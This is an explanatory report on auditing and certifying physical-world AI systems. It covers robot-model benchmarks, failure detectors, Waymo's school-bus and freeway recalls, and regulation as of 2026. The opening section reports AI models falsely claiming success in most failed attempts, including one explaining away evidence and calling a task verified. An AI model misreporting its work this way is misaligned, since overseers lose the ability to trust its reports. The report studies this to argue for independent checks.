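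GPT-6 Astra succeeded 50.0% of the time on the first attempt and 86.7% within three attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 47.5% and 82.5% of the time, respectively. In 87% of its first-attempt successes, GPT-6 Astra made an error and fixed it without a reset. π0.5, fine-tuned on successful runs, succeeded 6.5% of the time on the first attempt, but it was tested on a smaller set of 31 versions.

Retries from scratch helped much less. On the tasks where the scene resets after a failure, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 45% of first attempts. If attempts were independent, 83% of runs would succeed within three. When each retry used a fresh copy of the model with no memory, only 62% did, because the trap was still there. When the model kept its history, 86% did. A home robot would also need someone to put the objects back before each new attempt.

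On two tasks where failure was hard to see, the models reported success in 85% of failed attempts. In 69% of the false reports by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the model had noticed something odd and explained it away. In one run, Opus 5.5 mistook the resistance of a transparent lid for the bottom of a box and released a cube there. It later reported the task as verified, although both cubes were still lying on the lid. Telling Opus 5.5 to check every goal raised its success rate only from 0% to 13%, whereas telling it the hidden cause raised the rate to 88%.

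These rates come from tasks designed to mislead, so they do not show how often a warehouse robot would wrongly report success. But they are a strong reason not to rely on a model's own report to detect failures or to count successes in a reliability test. A scale under the box, or a camera that the model does not control, would be better. The models are also too slow to help a robot catch a falling glass, though this kind of reasoning can help it plan a second attempt. GPT-6 Astra used an average of 4.3 million tokens (pieces of text or image data) per run.

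### Failures that also blind the detector

Suppose a policy causes a dangerous failure once in 1,000 hours, a detector misses 10% of these failures, and the fallback handles all the rest. If misses are independent of the cause, a dangerous failure gets through once in 10,000 hours. Now suppose that a fifth of the failures have a cause that also blinds the detector, such as glare on the camera that both use. The share that gets through is

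0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

The rate is then 2.8 in 10,000 hours, nearly three times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Even a detector that missed only 1% of the other failures would leave the rate at 2.1 in 10,000 hours.

Detectors that read a policy's hidden states are especially likely to fail when the policy does. If glare hides a hand from the camera, the hidden states contain no trace of the hand and may look just like those of a normal run. Adding an independent sensor, such as a light curtain around the bench or a force sensor in the robot's wrist, reduces the share of failures that the policy and detector have in common. An evaluator can estimate that share by deliberately causing faults (covering a lens, freezing a video feed, overloading the processor) and counting how often both fail together. The fallback needs the same test, because it may depend on the same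 camera.

### When an industrial model should abstain

A model that advises plant operators can fall back by giving no advice. *Post-AGI Physical World Foundation Models* proposes a gate that recommends an action only if the plant stays within its safety limits on every predicted trajectory in a calibrated set. The set is calibrated with a conformal method that accounts for the plant's operating regime, such as start-up or steady production.

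Suppose a reactor must stay below 90 °C, and the model predicts a peak of 84 °C after a proposed change. In 99 earlier forecasts in the same regime, the developers measured how far the real peak rose above the predicted one, and the 90th smallest of these errors was 5 °C. The calibrated set therefore extends to 89 °C, and the gate recommends the change. If that error had been 7 °C, the set would have extended to 91 °C and the gate would have abstained.

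The 10% limit in this example applies to all forecasts, not only to those the gate approves. If the gate approves a fifth of the proposed changes, up to half of the approved ones could exceed their predicted range without breaking the limit. A gate that approves changes with low predicted peaks will also tend to select the model's overoptimistic forecasts. Calibration is a further problem because logs from ordinary operation contain few of the changes the model would recommend. Chronos-2 had a similar problem with heating settings.

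The gate is still a proposal. Its developers suggest testing it in shadow mode, in which the model makes recommendations that nobody follows and engineers compare its predictions with what the plant does. This is a safe first test, but it cannot show what would have happened if the operators had followed the advice. A test should also report how often the gate abstains, because a gate could avoid giving dangerous advice simply by abstaining every time.

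### Thresholds that adapt

When conditions change, a threshold from last year's data may be wrong. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) corrects it after every forecast. If α is the target miss rate, the method calculates the next range of outcomes with an adjusted rate αₜ, which it updates by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if not, and γ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. With α at 10% and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one forecast in ten misses.

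This gives the correct miss rate in the long run with no assumptions about the data. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, at most 111 of the first 1,000 forecasts can miss. But the guarantee limits only the total number of misses, so it would allow 900 hits followed by 100 misses in a row. For an hourly forecast of grid demand, that would mean about four days of wrong ranges, quite possibly during the heatwave that caused the shift.

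Later methods react faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the miss rate over shorter periods without requiring the size of the shift in advance, although the bounds depend on how fast conditions change. The method in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) stayed close to its 90% target after an abrupt change in a simulated test, while the alternatives did less well. Its ranges were also narrower, averaging 2.9 in width compared with 3.9 to 6.3 for the alternatives.

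All of these methods require the outcome of each forecast. Tomorrow's electricity demand is easy to check, while a five-day heat warning takes five days. For a robot's failure detector, the outcome can be impossible to learn, because once an alarm has stopped a run, nobody finds out whether the run would have succeeded. To keep the detector's alarm threshold up to date, an operator would have to let a random share of flagged runs continue, which is acceptable only where a failure would do no harm.

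## Auditing a deployed system and its repairs

Once a system is in use, an auditor can compare the reliability claim with what the system has done. Waymo's robotaxis are a good case because Waymo builds its driving software on a foundation model and US regulators publish many of its failures. The record includes two failures that recurred after Waymo repaired them.

### One model behind the driver, the simulator and the critic

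Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a foundation model with a fast part that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slow part that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The slow part is a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car.

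Waymo adapts this model for three jobs. The driver plans the car's movements, the simulator generates traffic and sensor data for testing, and the critic searches driving logs for mistakes. The full versions are too large for these jobs, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate them. A separate validation layer in the car then checks every path the driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks them. This layer is also AI-based, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*.

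Waymo's driver, critic and simulator all come from the same foundation model, so they may share its errors. This could weaken the critic as a check on the driver, which Waymo argues would risk "grading its own homework" without a good critic. If the model mistakes some arrangement of cones for an open lane, the driver might enter the lane, the critic might not flag the error, and the simulator might never produce the case as a failure. The validation layer may share some of this weakness, since the decoder also supplies signals for checking paths.

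An auditor can measure how much the critic misses by having people review a random sample of the encounters it passed. If they review 300 passed encounters with stopped school buses and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such passed encounters contain one.

### The crash record

Waymo says in a post that its cars have driven well over 100 million driverless miles and have had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. The post gives no crash counts, human benchmark or confidence interval, so an auditor can't use it to check the crash comparison. By August 2026 the fleet had driven more than 200 million miles.

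The 85% reduction over 56.7 million miles, which the Department for Transport cites, has a clearer basis. That research compared the cars' crashes per mile with police-recorded crashes of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. It is decent evidence that the cars were safer than the average driver there, but it has several weaknesses:

- Waymo did the research itself.
- Serious crashes are rare, so the estimate is imprecise. If human drivers would have had 13 serious-injury crashes over the same miles and the cars had two, that would be an 85% reduction, but the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 98%.
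- Robotaxis drive some of their miles empty. Fewer people are then in the car to be hurt, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in the driving.
- The data end in January 2025. Waymo has since changed its software many times and started carrying passengers on freeways.

Even 200 million miles are too few to compare death rates. At the 2024 US rate, human-driven vehicles would be in only about 3.4 fatal crashes over that distance.

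A crash comparison also leaves out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. For example, a car that drives past a stopped school bus while children are crossing does not raise the crash rate if it hits no one.

### Stopped school buses

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the reason for the investigation, which suggests a gap in incident reporting. Federal rules require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but driving around a bus does not count as a crash. By contrast, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and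 filed the required report five days later.

Waymo explained the cause of the school bus failures in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing. Tests of the prediction software alone could easily have missed this failure, because it came from the interaction between the new predictions and the older feature.

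The first known case was on 22 September, about a week after Waymo deployed the release widely. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December. The filing covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Those 12 are the citations Waymo linked to this cause. Austin's school district counted 19 incidents in a letter that NHTSA forwarded to Waymo with questions about a fix. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that five of these came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. Some of the cars in those five incidents may still have had the old software, since the rollout took until 17 November. A log of each car's software version would show whether they did.

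The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children board and leave buses. Waymo declined and said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district also supplied seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, and afterwards recorded two or three more violations.

At least one later incident had a different immediate trigger. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January 2026. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other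 vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause, but a software change that makes a car disregard whether it is blocking a bus would not prevent a person from giving a wrong answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall remedy was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had completed the software remedy.

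That does not show that the repair failed, because the period after the repair was much longer. About nine school weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the rollout, and about 36 between then and the query. If the cars drove the same distance each week and the repair cut the rate of violations by 70%, 55% of the violations would still have come after it, compared with 80% if the repair had done nothing. An auditor needs the counts and the mileage to distinguish these two cases, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency's public summary marks the total as confidential.

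Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. The 12 citations in the recall filing came over about seven weeks. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November would have produced about 34, so receiving none would be strong evidence of improvement if police and bus cameras were still catching violations as often as before. The lack of citations would not show which of Waymo's changes was responsible, and a car can also pass a bus illegally without being cited.

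### Closed freeway lanes

The 2026 freeway failures happened in at least three episodes. The first two rows of the table come from a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The third comes from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), as reported in the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

| Date | Place | What happened | Response |
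|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | Cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, six times in all | Freeway restrictions until Waymo had made operational changes |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Freeway restrictions, a recall and new software |
| 5 November | Highway 101 near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active construction closure | A state ban on freeway driving and a second recall |

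The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. According to the recall, the May events may have happened because the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help more.

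Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. It had restricted freeway driving in the meantime, so it had little or no ordinary driverless freeway driving in which to test the repair. Most of the evidence that the repair worked presumably came from simulation, test tracks and supervised drives.

The California ban took effect on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV as saying that the new incidents followed earlier "restrictions and corrective actions". The department also cited a 6 November case in which a Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo answered that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the state to resume. It also paused freeway driving everywhere else. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations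 of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall over closed freeway lanes. The remedy was still unfinished, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes. Another press report put the recall at 3,871 vehicles instead of 4,488, but that is the June figure and may have been carried over. Neither vehicle count measures how serious the problem is, because a software recall covers every car with the software. The count grows with the fleet even if the failure becomes rarer.

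Waymo's first response, in April, addressed missed signs at planned closures. In May, its cars entered closed lanes by driving between cones. An auditor who counted only repeats of the April cause would have recorded no recurrence in May. Auditors should therefore count failures by outcome, such as "drove in a closed lane", and record the diagnosed cause separately. The same applies to the 12 citations and 19 incidents with school buses.

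### A low crash rate can hide a recurring failure

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has about 19 injury crashes, 80% fewer than the 93 expected from human-driven vehicles. Suppose it also passes 50 stopped school buses a year, and that one pass in 1,000 injures a child. The bus failure then adds 0.05 injury crashes a year, or about 0.3% of the total, and would not be detectable from the crash rate for decades.

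If the crash comparison is right, taking the whole fleet off the road because of the failure involving buses would cause far more injuries than it prevented. But leaving the failure unfixed is also hard to defend, because it puts children at risk, every car has the same software, and the one-in-1,000 figure is a guess.

The best response is usually to narrow the system's operating domain until the repair has passed a test. California did this when it banned Waymo from freeways but still allowed it on other streets. Austin similarly asked Waymo to keep its cars away at school bus times, which would probably have been a small burden compared with a year of investigations.

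An auditor also has to look for patterns across failures. Waymo filed other recalls in 2026, including one after an unoccupied car encountered a flooded road (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*) and one after a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. Stop arms, cones, floodwater and hand signals all temporarily change what a car may do on a familiar road. This pattern may be a coincidence, since people also notice and report these situations, but it is a reason to test similar ones next, such as level crossings and temporary traffic lights.

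### Testing whether a repair worked

Suppose a fleet had 10 incidents before a repair and 4 after it, over equal mileage. If the repair did nothing, each of the 14 incidents was equally likely to fall before or after it. The chance that 4 or fewer would fall after it is

(1 + 14 + 91 + 364 + 1,001) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.09

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to choose 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 incidents out of 14. The one-sided p-value of 0.09 is too weak to establish whether the underlying incident rate fell. The observed rate fell by 60%, but the 95% interval runs from a 91% fall to a 39% rise.

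If the mileage differs, the chance that an incident falls after the repair is

mileage after / (mileage before + mileage after)

and the same calculation uses that in place of one half. The table shows how the result depends on the counts and the mileage:

| Incidents before | Incidents after | Mileage after ÷ mileage before | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.05 |
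| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 |

In the third row, the incident rate after the repair is the same as in the first, but twice the mileage makes the evidence stronger. The last row shows a common situation. A company finds a fault early, repairs it after three incidents, sees no more over the same distance, and announces success. Even if the repair did nothing, this record would occur one time in eight.

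The test assumes that incidents are independent, but the freeway incidents were not. Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May, probably because they were running the same software and encountered the same few sets of cones. Counting dates instead of cars leaves three dates with entries before the June repair and at least one after it, which is too few for any statistical test.

Mileage can also be the wrong measure of exposure. A car risks passing a stopped school bus only when it meets one. If the fleet drives as far in the summer holidays, when schools are closed, as it does in spring, incidents per mile will fall regardless of any change to the software. The number of stopped buses or lane closures that the cars encountered is a much better denominator. Waymo's logs should record these encounters, except those that the cars failed to recognise.

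Another problem is that companies tend to make repairs just after a bad spell, which can make a useless repair look effective. Suppose a type of failure averages five incidents a quarter, and the company starts a repair whenever a quarter has ten or more. The next quarter will average five again even if the repair does nothing. A quarter that bad has about a 3% chance of happening by luck, so a company that tracks 30 types of failure will see about one such spike every quarter. An auditor can reduce this bias by leaving out the incidents that triggered the repair and using an earlier period as the baseline.

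A staggered rollout helps more. Waymo installed its school bus update over 12 days, so updated and older cars were on the road at the same time. If a company picks at random which cars get an update first, holidays, weather or luck in the timing cannot explain the difference between the two groups. However, 12 days is too short to compare rare incidents, and a company should not leave a dangerous fault in half its fleet to get a better comparison.

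An auditor can get an answer sooner by counting near-misses. If cars near a stopped bus began to move off and then braked 100 times before the repair and 70 times after it, over the same number of encounters, the p-value would be about 0.01. This 30% fall would be stronger evidence than the 60% fall from 10 incidents to 4. But the auditor has to check that near-misses and incidents have the same cause, because a repair could make cars hesitate less without making them stop more often.

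The most direct test is to replay each recorded incident with the old software, to confirm that the replay reproduces the failure, and then with the new. Passing all 19 of Austin's incidents would be encouraging, but it would show only that the new software fails in fewer than about 15% of such situations. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 different encounters without a failure. Even that would allow up to ten violations a week in a fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week. The encounters also need to cover the conditions that affect the software's behavior, because a test in a quiet car park may not reproduce the moment on a busy road when the software classifies the car as blocking a bus.

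Finally, a repair may improve a system without making it reliable enough to meet its reliability claim. Suppose the claim allowed an average of one incident over the mileage in the first example. A fleet that just met this limit would have four or more incidents only 2% of the time. The auditor could then reject the claim with some confidence, even though the evidence that the repair helped is inconclusive.

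### What an outside examiner needs

Most of these checks are impossible with public data. An outside examiner would need at least the following:

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Sensor and decision logs | Whether the car failed to see the stop arm, or saw it and drove on |
| Exposure figures | Whether incidents fell because of the repair or because of the school holidays |
| Versions and changes, by car and date | Whether the five late incidents in Austin involved old software |
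| Near-misses | Whether a repair is working, before enough incidents have built up |
| Remote interventions | Whether the software has improved or people are covering for it |
| Safety case | Whether the company had considered the hazard, and what evidence it relied on |
| Access to rerun tests | Whether the old version fails and the new one passes |

The row on remote interventions matters because a car that asks for help at every bus may commit fewer violations without any improvement in its software. The system's safety then depends on how often the remote assistants are right. If they answered 1,000 questions a week with 99% accuracy, ten answers would be wrong. An examiner can measure their accuracy by inserting recorded scenes with known answers among the live questions. In its December 2025 request for information, NHTSA used a suitably broad definition of the system, which included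 software, hardware and data "on or off the vehicle".

The examiner should choose which logs to inspect. If the company selects them, it will tend to supply incidents that its critic flagged, and the examiner can't learn from those what the critic misses. Companies have fair reasons to protect passengers' privacy and their designs, but the examiner can work on the company's premises and publish only counts, exposure and conclusions. Publishing the number of incidents and the number of stopped buses encountered would reveal very little about how the software works.

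The company also has to keep old versions of the software runnable. Without them, an examiner cannot confirm that a replay reproduces the original failure, and the new version may pass only because the replay is too easy.

### When the parts come from different firms

Waymo is an unusually simple case because it writes the driving software and owns all the affected cars. A warehouse robot could combine a foundation model from one company, an adapter from a second and an arm from a third. (An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fits the model to a particular job.)

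Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that each firm in such a chain can generally see and control only the components it manages. They warn that audits of single components miss effects that arise from the combination. Their case study is language models, but the same division is likely with robots:

| Firm | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
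|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, weights, results on its own tests | What the robot does in a customer's building |
| Adapter developer | Demonstrations, adapter weights, instructions given to the model | What changed in a new version of the base model |
| Robot maker | Motor currents, controller settings, hardware faults | Why the policy issued a command |
| Warehouse operator | Broken goods, stoppages, injuries | Which versions and settings are in use |

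If the arm starts dropping more boxes, the model developer may have compressed the model to make it faster, the adapter developer may have reworded the instructions, or the robot maker may have softened the grip. Each firm can test its own part and find nothing wrong, because the fault may lie in how the parts interact. Waymo's school bus fault came from an interaction between a new prediction method and an old yielding feature, and its engineers could trace it because Waymo had all the logs itself.

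An examiner can look for the cause by swapping old and new versions of each component. Three components give eight combinations, and the examiner needs to test all eight because two changes may cause harm only when combined. This works only if every firm still has its old version and allows its use. Neumann and Singh note that open weights help only partly, since the software around an open model can still be closed.

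The operator should settle access in the purchase contract. Useful terms would be a version number for every component in every log entry, notice before any change, the right to stay on a fixed version, and a duty to share incidents with the other firms. Sharing incidents is valuable because a fault in a shared base model may show up first in another customer's warehouse. Small operators may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, in which case a regulator or an insurer would have to demand them.

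### Auditing a forecast

Weather forecasts are much easier to audit than control systems, because forecasts do not change the weather. An examiner can run an old and a new version of a weather model from the same starting states and compare both with what happened. Recorded traffic does not allow the same test of a driving system, because other drivers might have reacted differently to the new version.

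This requires two things from the forecaster. The first is an open archive of every forecast as issued, with its time of issue, model version and starting data. Without one, a company could publish only its successes, or quietly replace a forecast after a heatwave.

An auditor also needs a frozen copy of each version of the model. ECMWF changed its ensemble model partway through 2026, so an average score for that year mixes two versions. With frozen copies, an auditor can run both versions over the same ten summers, leaving out any years that either was trained on. Users who get forecasts from a company's online service should ask for a fixed version, because the provider may otherwise update the model without their noticing.

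Even with good records, an audit of the model alone may miss failures in how people use it. In the city with the heat warnings, the equivalent of a near-miss is a day that turned out to be dangerous after the model put the chance at 9%, just below the 10% at which the city acts. The equivalent of a remote intervention is a forecaster overruling the model. If the archive contains only the final warnings, a good forecaster's corrections can hide the model's errors, and the city may discover them only when that forecaster is away.

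## What certification asks for, and what these models can show

An audit compares a system's record with what its operator claimed. Certification usually comes earlier, when somebody formally attests that a product or company conforms to a stated rule. For a car in Europe, a government authority approves the vehicle type before the manufacturer sells copies of it. For most factory machines, the manufacturer signs its own declaration. (Strictly, "certification" means attestation by an independent body, and "conformity assessment" covers both.)

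Certification shows only that a product meets the requirements in the rule. For example, a driverless car can meet every US federal standard for brakes, lamps and seat belts even though no authority has examined how well its software drives.

### Why the usual software checks fit badly

Developers of flight software follow a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. They trace every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and every line back to a requirement. For the most critical software, they must also test that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a robot arm that stops when a hand is near or a door is open would need three tests: one with neither condition true, one with only the hand near, and one with only the door open.

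A neural network passes this kind of test almost automatically. Its program is a short loop of multiplications and additions with very few decisions, so processing a single camera image can run nearly every line. The developers then have close to 100% coverage but know almost nothing about the robot's behaviour, which depends on billions of learned numbers. Tracing fails for the same reason, because no line of code implements "do not crush paper cups". EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, says that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. Evidence about the data therefore has to replace part of the evidence that tracing provides for ordinary code.

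Certification also assumes a fixed product, but developers often replace these models. Even with unchanged weights, a model can give slightly different outputs on another chip or with another software library. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) proposes a "determinism budget", a stated limit on such differences. In closed loop, a small difference can grow, so two runs of the same test may end differently.

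Repeated trials can replace some of the missing proof. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports a talk at an expert meeting in which the speaker said that formal methods for ordinary software usually give a proof or a counterexample, while foundation models need statistical analysis. A certifier then has to accept a failure rate with a confidence level, and testing cannot confirm the lowest rates.

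### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Evidence required | Can current methods supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 (driverless vehicles) | Published, voluntary | A safety case and an independent assessment | Yes, but support for claims about rare failures is weak |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | Published, voluntary | Analysis of harm that occurs without a fault, and records of data and training | Mostly, except for hazards nobody has thought of |
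| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted in June 2026. Regulation 185 is open to objections until 30 January 2027 | Audited safety management, a safety case, tests and reports from operation | Partly |
| US federal vehicle standards | In force | The manufacturer's own certification of equipment and crash protection | Yes, because they don't test the driving model |
| California permits | Adopted in April 2026 | Test miles and a safety case | Yes, but the miles prove little |
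| ISO 10218 (industrial robots) | Revised in 2025, voluntary | Risk assessment, reliable safety functions and limits on contact | Yes, if the safety functions are conventional |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment, plus independent assessment of some learned safety functions | Yes for conventional safety functions, hardly for learned ones |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk management, data records, logs, human oversight and robustness | The documents, yes. Agreed thresholds are mostly missing |
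| EASA proposals and ED-324 / ARP6983 (aviation) | Drafts | A defined operating domain, representative data and tests of robustness | For small models with one narrow task |
| Weather models | No outside approval | Comparison with the current model | Yes, except for the rarest extremes |

### Road vehicles

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because they fall under two treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries, including the United States, that write such rules into their own law. Regulation 185 is not yet in force, so no manufacturer can hold an approval under it. It will take effect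 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of 30 July, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, both texts rely more on a safety management system (the company's procedures for finding and controlling hazards), a safety case and reports from operation than on tests with a pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that there is no single performance threshold. This is sensible for learned models, because a car could learn any fixed set of track manoeuvres. But it leaves a lot to each authority's judgement, so two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case. Britain has also found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provision for assessing them, according to a paper GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The motoring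 federation FIA calls the rules a beginning, not a "definitive validation" of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

Operational reports are useful sooner if they include events more common than crashes. In October, the European Commission presented tests of indicators based on such events, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, where guessing gives 0.5. The data come from human drivers, so the indicator still needs testing on automated cars, whose crashes may start differently.

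Companies can use several voluntary standards to build the safety case. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, such as when a working camera records a white lorry but the model mistakes it for sky. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that developers have to identify sensor limits and uncertainties and plan a safe response to them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on training data and learned components. UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, lists what a safety case has to cover but does not set a maximum crash rate. A company can produce all of these documents with existing methods, but they will leave out hazards it has not thought of, and it cannot show by testing before launch that those hazards are as rare as fatal crashes.

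An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. Gouweleeuw and Mostert, who work for the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, write in *ADAS L2 developments* (2026) that such a model may not meet all of UN Regulation 171, the rule for driver assistance, because engineers sometimes can't hold it to specific limits and traditional tests are hard to repeat exactly. Japan raised similar concerns in the UN talks in October and added that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident.

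Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law lets a manufacturer seek approval for technology that is incompatible with a rule if it explains the incompatibility and presents test results showing at least an equivalent level of safety. RDW's process then includes an audit of the company, checks of its safety concept and simulation tool, track tests, drives on public roads and monitoring after approval. At first, the approval covers only one country.

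The Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised driving system in April 2026. EU countries may vote on the system on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). Independent researchers called the safety statistics Tesla had supplied misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). The Dutch regulator, RDW, denied that Tesla's data were misleading, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). Whichever side is right, the statistics describe cars with a responsible driver at the wheel, so they cannot show how safely the model would drive alone.

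In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can demand a recall if a defect appears later. The agency is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with comments open until July 2027. States control access to their roads. California's April 2026 rules impose tougher permit and safety-case requirements, and robotaxi companies also need to satisfy the state's utilities commission, according to Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Automotive Fleet reports that a company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then for another 50,000 without one. For heavy vehicles, each phase is 500,000 miles.

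By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash show only that a car crashes fewer than 6,000 times per 100 million miles, a limit 18 times the human rate of 332. That mileage can reveal gross incompetence, but nearly all the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case. A permit is more useful for control than as evidence of safety, because the state can narrow it quickly, as it did when it took Waymo off the freeways.

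China has chosen a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Robots and machinery

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot itself and the other covers the whole application, including the gripper, the bench and the people nearby. The 2025 revision added limits on how hard a robot may touch someone, previously in a separate document. The standard can work for an arm that runs a foundation model, because the safety functions do not depend on the software that chooses the movements.

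Humanoids are harder to certify because cutting the power makes them fall. ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. For now, a manufacturer can most easily make a convincing safety case by keeping people out of the robot's reach.

The EU Machinery Regulation lets manufacturers assess most machines themselves. An independent body has to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether that includes a model whose weights stay fixed after sale. The regulation also requires a machine with such behaviour to keep to its defined task and movement space. A simple controller can enforce the movement space, but it is much harder to check that the machine keeps to its task.

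The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to regulate AI in machinery mainly through the Machinery Regulation, so that is the first law for a robot maker to check. A company that buys its base model may struggle to meet the data requirements of either law, because the model's developer may not reveal what it trained on.

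### Aviation

EASA divides AI into levels by how much the person does. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it works with one and can act under oversight, and at Level 3 it may run with little or no human intervention. The agency's first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In June 2026, the agency published non-binding draft guidance that extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026).

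The matching industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on how the standard applies to reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

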